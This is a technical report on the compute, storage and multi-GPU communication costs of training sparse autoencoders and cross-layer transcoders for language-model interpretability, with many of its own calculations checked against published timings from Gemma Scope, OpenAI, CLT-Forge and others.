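Vafaii and colleagues timed three other methods alongside the BatchTopK runs discussed earlier, for the first million tokens on eight H200s. The ratios to BatchTopK are this report's own calculations.

| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field, 20 steps | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.7 s | 3.0 s (1.10×) | 2.7 s (1.00×) | 33.1 s (12.2×) |
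| 65,536 | 9.2 s | 10.7 s (1.17×) | 10.2 s (1.10×) | 119.0 s (12.9×) |
| 131,072 | 17.9 s | 20.1 s (1.12×) | 19.9 s (1.11×) | 234.7 s (13.1×) |
| 524,288 | 70.1 s | 77.4 s (1.10×) | 78.3 s (1.12×) | 989.3 s (14.1×) |

BeFOND, their own method, has no encoder. It gives each latent a probability of being active and refines all the probabilities together, so that latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. It then updates the dictionary with natural gradients, which rescale each change so that rarely active latents can learn at about the same rate as common ones.

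During training, BeFOND draws a random number of inference steps for each batch, 16 on average. The matrix products in these steps take about 5.5 times the FLOPs of a dense BatchTopK step (calculated here), which accounts for less than half of the measured ratio. The dictionary update adds an approximate matrix calculation with repeated linear solves, and BeFOND also runs inference on separate examples to update its starting probabilities. The published times don't separate these parts. BeFOND saves memory by not sending gradients back through the inference steps, so it doesn't have to store those steps.

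A Matryoshka SAE requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. Here the first 4,096 latents, the first 16,384 and the full dictionary each had their own loss. HierarchicalTopK nests sparsity levels instead of widths. If the code decodes every level separately, the extra products would add 12%, 16%, 8% and 2% to the step's FLOPs, from the narrowest dictionary to the widest (calculated here). Measured step time rose by 10%, 17%, 12% and 10%, which is close to the calculated figures at the first two widths. At the widest, most of the extra time must come from something else, perhaps each level's additional loss for reviving dead latents.

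### Why 20 steps seem to take no longer than one

The mean-field method also refines a probability for every latent, but trains its dictionary with Adam. It runs twenty refinement steps with two dense products each. Together these take 6.7 times the FLOPs of a dense BatchTopK step, yet the two methods' measured times differ by at most 12%. At the largest width, this implies 154 TFLOP/s per GPU for the mean-field method and 26 for BatchTopK (calculated here).

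The H200's ordinary FP32 units peak at 67 TFLOP/s, so the mean-field runs must have used the matrix units if each step computed both matrix products. Both methods stored their numbers in FP32, but mean-field ran in JAX and BatchTopK in PyTorch. By default, JAX lets the matrix units round FP32 inputs to TF32, while PyTorch keeps full FP32 precision. Vafaii and colleagues don't state which precision mode either method used. If BatchTopK had also used TF32, its step at the largest width might have taken 87 to 191 ms instead of 287 ms, depending on how much of that time went to matrix products. Mean-field inference would then have taken 1.7 to 3.7 times as long as BatchTopK (calculated here).

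The difference in batch size, by contrast, slowed mean-field, which used 2,048 tokens per step to BatchTopK's 4,096 and so updated its weights twice as often. With equal batches, mean-field might have saved about 6 of its 78 seconds at the largest width, if both methods divide the work between GPUs in the same way (calculated here). JAX also compiles many operations together, which can remove some passes over memory, but nobody has measured that effect here. Of these differences, only precision looks large enough to offset most of a 6.7-fold gap in FLOPs.

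Each cell has only one run, so the apparent tie at 16,384 latents could be chance. Matryoshka took longer at all four widths, so it is probably slower, but the variation between 10% and 17% may mean little. BeFOND's gap is far too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain because all four of its runs used the same seed and so drew the same numbers of inference steps. Another seed could plausibly shift all four run times together by about 6% (calculated here).

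### What BeFOND's extra time buys

After 50 million tokens at the largest width, a single BeFOND latent detected known concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for BatchTopK and 77.4% for Matryoshka. The gap was wider on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute without disturbing others. BeFOND scored 0.827, BatchTopK 0.748 and Matryoshka 0.743. Mean-field inference scored 0.685 and was also the worst at single-latent detection. Repeated refinement is evidently not enough by itself, and the way BeFOND learns its dictionary probably matters.

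Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND needs little data. At the largest width, it matched the detection accuracy of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used to train them. But BatchTopK reached practically the same accuracy with 50 million tokens, and at the measured speeds this would take less time, just under an hour compared with about 1 hour 40 minutes for BeFOND (calculated here).

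On RAVEL, BeFOND with 16,384 latents scored 0.786, higher than BatchTopK or Gemma Scope at any width tested, and took less than half as long per token as BatchTopK with 524,288 latents. Its single-latent accuracy was about the same as the wider BatchTopK SAE's. For someone who needs selective interventions more than a large catalogue of concepts, a small dictionary with a slow method could be the faster choice. Each later use is slower, though, because the ten inference steps used in these tests take about 21 times the arithmetic of an encoder pass over a dictionary of the same width (calculated here).

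Better training recipes can close part of the quality gap without iterative inference. On synthetic data with 16,384 known concepts, matching pursuit recovered the true directions with an average correlation of 0.81, against 0.54 for BatchTopK. Keeping more latents alive, retuning sparsity and decaying the learning rate raised BatchTopK to 0.81 and JumpReLU to 0.86. BeFOND stayed ahead at 0.90. Matching pursuit still detected rare concepts better than the improved BatchTopK.

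## Producing, storing and reading activations

The step times so far are for activations already in GPU memory. A team first has to produce these activations by running a language model (the base model) over millions or billions of tokens. It can then train the dictionary on them immediately, or write them to disk and read them back later. Many FLOP comparisons between dictionary designs omit this work, even though running the base model can take far more arithmetic than training a narrow dictionary.

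### The base model's share of the arithmetic

A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per token for every parameter it uses. It can stop at the layer the dictionary reads, so running Gemma 2 9B halfway takes about 9 billion FLOPs per token. Training an SAE on the resulting activations takes 12Fd FLOPs per token with dense products, or a little over 2Fd with sparse kernels. The table assumes d = 3,584 and k = 64, and all values are calculated here.

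| Latents | Dense training, FLOPs per token | Base model ÷ dense training | Base model ÷ sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.70 billion | 13 | 75 |
| 131,072 | 5.6 billion | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 45 billion | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With dense matrix products, the base model does 13 times as much arithmetic as an SAE with 16,384 latents, but an SAE with a million latents does 5 times as much as the model. The two do equal amounts at about 209,000 latents, or about 1.26 million with sparse kernels (both figures calculated here). As kernels improve, the base model therefore accounts for a growing share of the remaining arithmetic.

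This limits how much a better dictionary design can save. Halving the arithmetic of the dense 16,384-latent SAE removes only 3.6% of the total if the base model runs for that SAE alone (calculated here). The time saving is probably somewhat larger, because a forward pass consists mainly of large matrix products, while much of an SAE step's time goes to memory traffic.

### Generating activations during training

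For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B without storing activations in advance. A token of text takes 2 bytes, but its activation vector takes 8,192 bytes in BF16. The base model fills a buffer, and the SAE trains on vectors drawn from it in random order. When the SAE has used half the buffer, the base model refills it and the code shuffles it again. Shuffling matters because vectors from the same document tend to resemble one another.

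This works on a single A100 and needs no large disk. He and colleagues estimate that storing the activations instead would take about 2 TB and a disk that reads at least 500 MB/s. At that speed, a disk delivers about 61,000 vectors per second, while an A100 running half of Llama 3.1 8B could produce at most 39,000 per second at its BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s (both rates calculated here). Reading stored activations is therefore faster than recomputing them.

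The 2 TB would hold only about 244 million vectors (calculated here), so a longer run without repeated data would need a much larger disk. Regenerating activations, however, repeats work whenever several SAEs use the same ones. He et al. name this repeated work as the main limitation of their method. They trained SAEs of two widths at each position in the model, which doubles the base model's computation if each SAE trains separately.

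### Storing 17 PiB

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, took the opposite approach and wrote all their activations to hard drives in 32-bit precision. They trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They report storing about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens at one site of the 9B model, and about 17 PiB for all sites of both models.

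This report's calculations support both figures. A vector of 3,584 four-byte numbers takes 14,336 bytes, and 8 billion of them take 104 TiB. The two models have 204 sites in total. If every site stored 8 billion vectors as wide as its model's residual stream, the total would be about 18 PiB. Storing the numbers in 16 bits each would have halved that total.

Lieberum and colleagues wanted to be able to retrain SAEs at will and to vary sparsity separately from other settings. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, and they expect this to hold in general. The comparison depends heavily on prices. At the cloud price of about $0.79 per terabyte per day given in one forum replication of SAE training, storing activations for one site of the 9B model for ten days would cost about $900. Regenerating them takes about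 40 hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed, so storage would be cheaper only if an H100 cost more than $22 an hour (calculated here), which is well above usual rental prices. Google's own hard drives may cost far less than cloud storage.

Larger base models favour storage because they do more arithmetic for each byte of activations they produce. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The compressed activations took about 33 TB. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes needed six hours, or about 476 GPU-hours. At the same cloud price, storing the activations for ten days would cost about $260, less than regenerating them unless a GPU costs under $0.55 an hour (calculated here).

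Goodfire also estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week for the same pass through the model, more than 25 times as long (calculated here). The faster version runs inside an inference server, software that keeps GPUs busy by merging many requests, and it processes existing text instead of generating new text one token at a time. The forward pass only copies each activation to a spare buffer in GPU memory. Separate threads then move the data to the CPU, compress it and write it to disk, so the GPU doesn't wait for them.

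Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first release (calculated here). The second release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, and their input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

### When reading sets the pace

SAEs are shallow, so they process stored activations quickly. Lieberum and colleagues say that training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B requires more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads to avoid waiting for data. Their step time supports this figure. They processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 ms for an SAE with 131,072 latents, using eight of Google's TPUv3 AI chips. If the activations came from the 9B model, the disks had to supply 1.2 GiB/s (calculated here). An SAE with 16,384 latents does an eighth of the arithmetic and could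 use data up to eight times as fast. For small SAEs, the researchers found that even copying data from the host computer to the chips took longer than the training step.

Several training jobs reading the same files would multiply the load on the disks, so Lieberum and colleagues put data servers between the disks and the jobs. Each server reads one contiguous slice of the data for a given layer and site, and keeps a buffer of batches that all the jobs can request, continually replacing the oldest batches with new ones. Each job records which batches it has processed. If a job falls behind, the servers go through the data again and supply what it missed. Jobs running at different speeds may therefore receive different data, or receive it in a different order, but the researchers considered the gain in efficiency well worth this.

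Faster kernels shorten a training step only if activations can be read fast enough. The table uses the example from earlier sections (Gemma 2 2B, F = 65,536, 4,096 tokens per step, one H100), where sparse kernels cut the shortest possible step from 11.7 to 6.6 ms. It assumes BF16 activations and disk reads that overlap fully with training, so the slower of the two determines the step time. If the base model runs on the same GPU as the SAE, its time adds to the step. All values are calculated for this report.

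| Source of activations | Time to supply a batch | With dense step | With sparse step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk at 0.5 GB/s | 37.7 ms | 37.7 ms | 37.7 ms | 1.0× |
| Disk at 2 GB/s | 9.4 ms | 11.7 ms | 9.4 ms | 1.2× |
| Disk at 4 GB/s | 4.7 ms | 11.7 ms | 6.6 ms | 1.8× |
| Half of the base model, at peak speed | 10.8 ms | 22.5 ms | 17.4 ms | 1.3× |

The forum replication hit this limit with a Switch SAE of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. On a cloud GPU with 16 GB of memory, an ordinary TopK SAE used about 50 MB of activations per second, so the GPU was the bottleneck. The Switch SAE used about 550 MB/s, but the standard download tools could not sustain more than 250 MB/s from cloud storage. At that rate, an 11-fold speed-up would have shrunk to fivefold (calculated here). Downloading many pieces in parallel raised the rate above 1,000 MB/s, and training on 300 million tokens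 then took 26 minutes, excluding the time to generate the activations. The author's rough profiling suggested that reading would again be the main limit on a faster GPU.

### Compressing the cache

Compressing activations reduces the number of bytes to read but adds a decoding step. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on stored GPT-2 small activations, using one A100 and a local disk. The table gives throughput in thousands of tokens per second.

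| Stored format | Decoded on the CPU | Decoded on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 117.0 | 118.5 |
| FP16 | 114.6 | 121.0 |
| 4-bit | 92.9 | 129.1 |

The 4-bit files were about an eighth the size of the FP32 files, but training was at most 1.09 times as fast. At these speeds, FP32 activations need only about 360 MB/s (calculated here), which the local disk could supply. When the CPU did the decoding, the 4-bit version was slower than no compression because the loader was busy 99% of the time. With decoding moved to the GPU, reading, decoding and shuffling together took only 8% of the training time.

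Compression matters more for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which need the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer for each token. Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present a library that can either generate activations during training or read them from a compressed cache. They describe generating as significantly slower. A cache pays only if the team uses the activations often enough to make up for the time spent writing them. If no work overlaps, the condition follows from the time per token of each operation:

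```
number of uses  >  (generate + write) / (generate − read)
```

For half of Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 at half its peak speed, with a disk that reads and writes at 500 MB/s, the right-hand side is 1.9, so caching saves time from the second use. It never saves time if reading activations takes as long as generating them. A CLT for Llama 3.2 1B comes much closer to that point, because the base model is small and fast and each token needs 131 KB of activations in 16-bit numbers. On the same A100, an uncompressed cache would have to deliver about 8 GB/s to match generation speed (all calculated here).

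The slowdown from generating activations in CLT-Forge probably comes mostly from the implementation, such as the time spent waiting for each new batch, because generation adds little arithmetic. The library's example CLT for Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.5 million latents, and a dense training step takes about 184 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2.5 billion for a full pass of the base model. Even if each of eight GPUs repeated that pass, it would add only about 11% to the work (both calculated here).

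To shrink the cache, Draye and colleagues round activations to 8-bit integers and then apply a general-purpose compressor. They report that this makes the cache 4 to 7 times smaller than with 16-bit numbers. Rounding alone would halve it, so the rest of the reduction comes from the compressor. For 300 million tokens of the Llama model, the cache shrinks from about 20 TB to 4 TB, and reconstruction quality drops by 2 to 3%. The library also supports 4-bit and 2-bit integers, which make the cache 7 to 12 times smaller but add more error.

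The 20 TB is hard to reconcile with a CLT's need for both inputs and outputs at each layer. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and d = 2,048, so storing one vector per layer in 16-bit numbers takes 20 TB, and storing both inputs and outputs takes 39 TB. The same fivefold reduction would bring the 39 TB down to about 8 TB (all three sizes are calculated here), so anyone planning a similar cache should probably allow for that much.

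CLT-Forge sets one scale per layer from the largest activation, which can make the rounding coarse. A few entries of the activation vector are often much larger than the rest, so most values share only a few of the available levels. Yeung found the same weakness in 4-bit storage with one scale per token. An SAE trained on activations stored this way recovered 15.6% of the original SAE's frequently active latents, while retraining on the original data with a different random seed recovered 23.0%. Rescaling each entry by its own mean and spread before rounding raised the figure to 38.0% without making the files larger. Explained variance stayed nearly the same across the better formats even as the share of recovered latents fell, so it's a poor test of whether compression is safe.

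### Using each activation more than once

A team can also store fewer activations and train on them repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct. At 1.28 billion tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with about 16,000 latents needed only 20 million distinct activations, each used 64 times, to come within 0.005 of the best explained variance. This reduced storage from 9.54 TiB to 152.6 GiB, which fits in the main memory of a large server, so training would need to read the disk only once. An SAE with about 128,000 latents needed 160 million distinct activations, so storage fell eightfold.

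The base model also does less computation. Koriagin and colleagues' formula for an ideal pipeline implies that total arithmetic would fall 9.5-fold for the narrower SAE but only 1.9-fold for the wider one, where SAE training accounts for more of the work (calculated here with dense products). They did not measure running time and trained each configuration once. At their largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to SAE width. If the same held for Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,072 latents could train from about 2 TiB of activations per site instead of 100 TiB (calculated here), but nobody has tested this at 8 billion training tokens.

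Sharing activations between SAEs reduces the base model's compute per SAE in the same way. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs for about 400 combinations of site and width, so each combination has about five levels of sparsity. Most sites of the 9B model have two widths, and therefore about ten SAEs. Sharing activations among ten SAEs reduces the base model's 9 billion FLOPs per token to 0.9 billion per SAE. Halving the arithmetic of a 16,384-latent SAE would then save 22% of the combined total instead of 3.6%. One full pass can supply all 126 sites at once, at 0.14 billion FLOPs per site, a fifth of what it takes to train one such SAE (all calculated here). But the team then has to store activations from every site or train on all of them at the same time.

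*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports measured GPU time for both producing activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion and training SAEs on them. Generating 52,500 images and extracting their activations took about 11 GPU-hours on A100s, while training all the reported SAE configurations took about 672. Because the configurations shared the same activations, producing those activations took less than 2% of the combined GPU-hours (calculated here).

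## Memory and communication across many GPUs, and cross-layer transcoders

Most of the calculations so far are for a dictionary that fits on one GPU. The widest dictionaries and most cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) don't fit, because training keeps several numbers in memory for every weight. Splitting a dictionary over several GPUs solves this, but the GPUs must then exchange data at every step, and a FLOP count doesn't include that traffic.

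### How large a dictionary fits on one GPU

In FP32, storing each parameter with its gradient and two Adam averages takes 16 bytes. An 80 GB H100 can therefore hold at most 5 billion parameters, or an SAE with about 610,000 latents at d = 4,096 (calculated here). The real limit is lower because the pre-activations also need memory. Keeping a moving average of the weights, as Gao and colleagues do, adds another 4 bytes per parameter.

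Lower precision helps, but not equally for all four numbers. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that 16-bit weights performed well when they trained CLTs. Adam's averages had to stay in FP32, with random instead of fixed rounding, to keep training stable, although 8-bit averages worked in some cases. The researchers also had some success with a version of Adam that drops one of the two averages, but they were still evaluating it.

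| Training state | Bytes per parameter | Widest SAE on one H100, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in FP32 | 16 | 610,000 latents |
| 16-bit weights and gradients, FP32 averages | 12 | 810,000 latents |
| The same, with only one average | 8 | 1.2 million latents |
| 16-bit weights and gradients, 8-bit averages | 6 | 1.6 million latents |

The byte counts and widths are this report's own calculations and don't set aside memory for activations. Even the most compact version fits less than three times as many latents, so a dictionary with tens of millions of latents needs many GPUs in any number format.

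### Splitting the tokens or splitting the latents

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes its own share of the tokens. The copies have to stay identical, so before each update the GPUs sum their gradients in an all-reduce, which leaves every GPU with the same total. Data parallelism speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs for weights.

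Sharding by latents divides the dictionary instead. Each GPU holds the encoder and decoder directions of some of the latents, and all GPUs process the same tokens. Each one computes a partial reconstruction from its own latents, and an all-reduce adds the partial results together. Every GPU then has the full error and can work out the gradients of its own latents without further help. The two methods exchange very different amounts:

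```
data parallelism      2Fd numbers per step    (gradients)
sharding by latents    Bd numbers per step    (partial reconstructions)
```

*RPEG* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes the same pattern for language models, in which data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters and traffic from splitting individual layers grows with tokens times width. Sharding a dictionary sends less data than data parallelism when the batch has fewer than 2F tokens, as is the case for almost any wide SAE.

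For the 524,288-latent SAE timed by Vafaii and colleagues, the earlier estimate had eight H200s exchanging 9.7 GB of gradients per step, which takes about 38 ms. With sharding, they would instead exchange partial reconstructions, which for the same 4,096 tokens come to 38 MB in FP32 and take about 0.15 ms. Each GPU would also update only its own eighth of the weights, in 1.8 ms instead of 14 ms. With BF16 products, the lower bound for the step would fall from about 60 ms to about 10 ms, at the same FLOP count (all calculated here). BatchTopK would add a small exchange to find the largest pre-activations across all GPUs.

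Sharding also lowers the critical batch size from about 66,000 tokens with eight data-parallel H100s to 8,300, the same as on a single GPU, because each GPU runs all the tokens through the weights it updates.

As sharding spreads the latents over more GPUs, each GPU has fewer to compute but still exchanges a full-sized reconstruction, so the exchange eventually takes longer than the computation. On H100s in BF16, the exchange takes as long as the encoder product when each GPU holds about 4,400 latents, assuming NVLink's 450 GB/s in each direction. NVLink usually connects only the eight GPUs of one server. Between servers, at 50 GB/s per GPU, the two times are equal at about 40,000 latents per GPU (both figures calculated here). Neither B nor d affects these figures, although a larger batch reduces the share of time lost to start-up delay.

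### OpenAI's 512-way sharding

Gao and colleagues combined data parallelism with sharding to train their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. They split the dictionary into 512 shards of about 33,000 latents each.

Memory alone probably didn't require so many shards. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's activations, but each 1,000 entries of width would add about 0.54 TB of FP32 training state. At an illustrative width of 10,000 entries, the state would take 5.4 TB and fit on 68 GPUs with 80 GB each. The pre-activations for a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size used in most of the experiments, would take another 4.4 TB in BF16 if the code stores them all at once (all calculated here). This is consistent with the researchers' remark that pre-activations account for much of the memory.

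TopK complicates sharding because no GPU holds all the pre-activations of a token. The k largest could all lie in one shard, so to be certain of finding them, each of the 512 shards would have to send its own k largest values, a total of 512 × k candidates per token. Gao and colleagues instead gather a shortened list, with a capacity factor of 2 per shard. If that term has its usual meaning, each shard has room for twice its average share, so all shards together send about 2 × k candidates per token, 256 times fewer (calculated here). A shard that holds more of the k largest than it has room for loses some of them, which makes the selection slightly approximate. The researchers say that further savings are possible but would require changes to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library.

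Two standard methods for splitting large language models across GPUs didn't apply to SAEs. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, but an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) spreads the weights over all GPUs and collects each layer's weights just before that layer runs. This saves memory when each layer is a small part of the network, but each of an SAE's two matrices is half of it. Having so few layers also leaves little arithmetic to do while the GPUs communicate. Gao and colleagues overlapped the exchange of encoder gradients and the copying of data to the GPUs with other work, which they say gave a small improvement.

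They found that large batches were very important for reducing parallelism overhead. The formulas above suggest that most of this benefit came from data parallelism, where the GPUs exchange gradients once per step regardless of how many tokens the step contains.

### Why cross-layer transcoders grow so fast

A CLT has one encoder per layer of the base model. Latents at layer 1 write to all L layers, those at layer 2 to L − 1 layers, and those at the last layer only to their own. If F is the number of latents per layer:

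```
encoders    =  L
decoders    =  L + (L − 1) + ... + 1  =  L(L + 1)/2
parameters  =  F × d × L(L + 3)/2
```

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, this makes 12 encoders and 78 decoders, according to the documentation of *Cross-Layer Coding*, an open library for training CLTs. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, have 2L matrices in total, so a CLT with the same number of latents has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters. The ratio is 3.75 for GPT-2 small and 11.25 for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers (calculated here).

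The table applies the formula to six CLTs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the first. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the sizes of two open CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The last two are hypothetical runs for which Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute. Parameter counts and training state are calculated here, with 16 bytes per parameter.

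| Base model | Layers | Latents per layer | Parameters | Training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Goodfire) | 12 | 49,152 | 3.4 billion | 54 GB |
| Llama 3.2 1B (open CLT) | 16 | 32,768 | 10.2 billion | 163 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B (open CLT) | 26 | 16,384 | 14.2 billion | 228 GB |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT-Forge) | 16 | 65,536 | 20.4 billion | 326 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 26 | 77,000 | 67 billion | 1.1 TB |
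| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 42 | 119,000 | 403 billion | 6.5 TB |

Each of these dictionaries is larger than the model it describes, and the last is about 44 times as large (calculated here). Only Goodfire's would fit in a single H100's memory during FP32 training.

### Gemma Scope 2: linear FLOPs, quadratic weights

McDougall and colleagues report that parameters and naive FLOPs for the CLTs in Gemma Scope 2 grow with the square of the number of layers. A variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels reduced the growth in FLOPs to roughly linear, because nearly all the arithmetic is then in the encoders, and there is only one encoder per layer.

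Sparse kernels therefore save much more in a CLT than in an SAE. With 16 layers, using them for everything except the encoders' forward pass would reduce the FLOPs of a step up to 27-fold. Ameisen and colleagues estimate a saving of up to L/2, or eightfold in this case, which may leave out the savings in the backward pass. Even if FLOPs grow linearly with depth, time may not, because the GPUs still have to fetch one decoder direction per active latent for every layer it writes to. This memory traffic grows with the square of the depth if the number of active latents per layer stays fixed as models get deeper, and about linearly if the total for the whole model stays fixed (all calculated here).

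The optimiser doesn't benefit from sparse kernels at all, since Adam updates every decoder weight. Comparing its time with that of the encoders' forward pass, as for SAEs, gives a new critical batch size:

```
B  =  28 × (peak / bandwidth) × (L + 3)/4
```

On H100s, this is about 8,300 tokens for a single-layer dictionary, 39,000 for a 16-layer CLT and 60,000 for a 26-layer one (calculated here). McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. At that size on an H100, the update for a 26-layer CLT would take almost 15 times as long as the encoders' forward pass (calculated here). They trained on Google's own chips, whose ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth differs, but the factor of (L + 3)/4 applies to any hardware.

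To hold the weights, the team used what it calls extreme model sharding, splitting the decoders over many devices, and kept data parallelism to a minimum to avoid all-reduces of the gradients. In an appendix to the joint post, the DeepMind researchers describe a sparse decoder for this set-up. The total number of active latents is divided evenly among layers and shards, and each shard picks its fixed quota from each layer. This avoids OpenAI's exchange of candidates, but each latent is ranked only against others in the same shard and layer. If a token's strongest latents lie in one shard, the method drops some of them and keeps weaker ones elsewhere.

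McDougall and colleagues still found that multi-layer dictionaries took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so they started from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Joining these produced many near-duplicates, because neighbouring layers represent many of the same concepts. They therefore selected latents layer by layer, from first to last, and excluded the latents in later layers whose encoder directions were most similar to each selected latent's decoder direction. The joined dictionary has more active latents than the target, so they lowered the number gradually over 50,000 training steps.

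The report says this reduced wall-clock time but doesn't say by how much. As evidence that the starting point was good, McDougall and colleagues show that the decoder directions of one multi-layer dictionary stayed fairly close to their initial values throughout training. But the directions could also have stayed close because training got stuck, and telling which is true would require a comparison with a run from random weights.

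Even with these methods, Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. With the same total number of latents, a CLT for the 27-billion-parameter model would have about ten times as many weights as one for the 1-billion-parameter model, because the larger model has 62 layers instead of 26 and each decoder direction is 4.7 times as long (calculated here).

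For the larger models, the team trained crosscoders on four layers each. In this version, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs the activations of that layer and the later ones in the set. A latent therefore has 2.5 decoder directions on average, compared with 31.5 in a CLT for the largest model. A crosscoder with a million latents for that model has about 20 billion parameters (calculated here), about as many as the largest open CLT for a 1-billion-parameter model.

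### CLT-Forge: 17 hours on eight H100s

Draye and colleagues trained that open CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with their CLT-Forge library. It has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, two thirds as many as in the library's example configuration discussed earlier. Training on 307 million tokens took 17 hours and 35 minutes on one server with eight H100s. The CLT explained 74.6% of the variance with an average of 22.5 active latents.

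Data parallelism was impossible because every GPU would have had to hold all 326 GB of training state. In practice the state was somewhat smaller. The library's documentation recommends BF16 weights and activations with 32-bit gradient states, which would take roughly 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, or 31 to 36 GB on each of eight GPUs (calculated here).

Draye and colleagues sharded by latents, as Ameisen and colleagues had done. They report that this greatly reduced memory per GPU and raised throughput compared with data parallelism, though they show the comparison only as a chart. They call FSDP suboptimal for CLTs, and a rough estimate of the traffic, calculated here, supports this. With FSDP, each GPU would collect all 41 GB of BF16 weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then exchange gradients of the same size. Over NVLink, this would take about 240 ms per step.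 Sharding by latents instead requires exchanging the partial reconstructions of 8,192 tokens at all 16 layers, which would take about 2 ms.

One disadvantage of sharding here is that every GPU needs the same activations. A batch of 8,192 tokens has about 1.1 GB of MLP inputs and outputs in 16-bit numbers (calculated here). Each GPU has to load all of it, instead of the eighth it would load under data parallelism.

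The run was far from the hardware's limits. It made about 37,500 updates, each taking 1.7 seconds. Per update, dense products would need at least 127 ms, Adam 21 ms and the exchange 2 ms, together less than a tenth of the measured time. Utilisation was about 7.5% if all products were dense, and lower if some were sparse (all calculated here). Communication between the GPUs can't explain the gap unless it ran far below NVLink's speed. Draye and colleagues don't break down the time, but the rest could have gone to loading activations or to running the many decoder products in small pieces. The documentation mentions processing 1,024 tokens at a time on this hardware.

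The same library was also used to train a CLT for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer, on 209 million tokens. The Llama run took about 18 times as many FLOPs by a dense count, but only 3.5 times as long (calculated here). Part of the reason is that the GPT-2 run used FP32 and the Llama run used BF16.

### When sparse decoding pays in a CLT

CLT-Forge switches from a dense to a sparse decoder once few enough latents are active. Draye and colleagues measured the break-even point for CLTs of different widths at d = 2,048:

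| Latents per layer | Break-even, measured | Break-even by the roofline model (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (8×) | about 20 active latents | 56 |
| 32,768 (16×) | about 50 | 111 |
| 65,536 (32×) | about 100 | 222 |

Both columns rise with width, as expected, but the measured values are less than half of the calculated ones. The choice of kernel might explain the gap. CLT-Forge uses PyTorch's embedding_bag function. EleutherAI contributed tests to the joint post that used about a million tokens, with 128 of 524,288 latents active. In those tests, the decoder's forward pass took 1.87 seconds with embedding_bag and 0.84 seconds with OpenAI's and Meta's kernels. A decoder 2.2 times as fast would raise the break-even at the largest width from 100 to about 220 (calculated here). The close match with the calculated column is partly luck, since the two groups used different tests and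 probably different GPUs.

A kernel with a fast forward pass can have a slow backward pass. In the same tests, the backward pass took 3.62 seconds with OpenAI's kernel and 1.81 with Meta's. Lindsey and colleagues explain that in OpenAI's version many threads add to the same memory locations, whereas Meta's sorts the entries first. They still recommend PyTorch's standard compressed format for most purposes. It took 0.87 seconds for the forward pass and 1.96 for the backward pass, and it allows a different number of active latents for each token.

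In the Llama run, the number of active latents fell below 100 about a third of the way through, so sparse decoding could have helped for the rest of training. It is unclear whether it did. Draye and colleagues write elsewhere that they don't enforce a fixed sparsity, which rules out specialised kernels. The 17 hours may therefore come from dense decoding throughout.

### Anthropic's estimates and the number of GPUs behind them

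Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for two CLTs on open models:

| Base model | Latents | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The usual count for dense training, six FLOPs per parameter per token, gives totals within about 6% of these estimates (our calculation), so the estimates assume no sparse kernels. They also appear to cover only the CLT, not the base model's forward passes.

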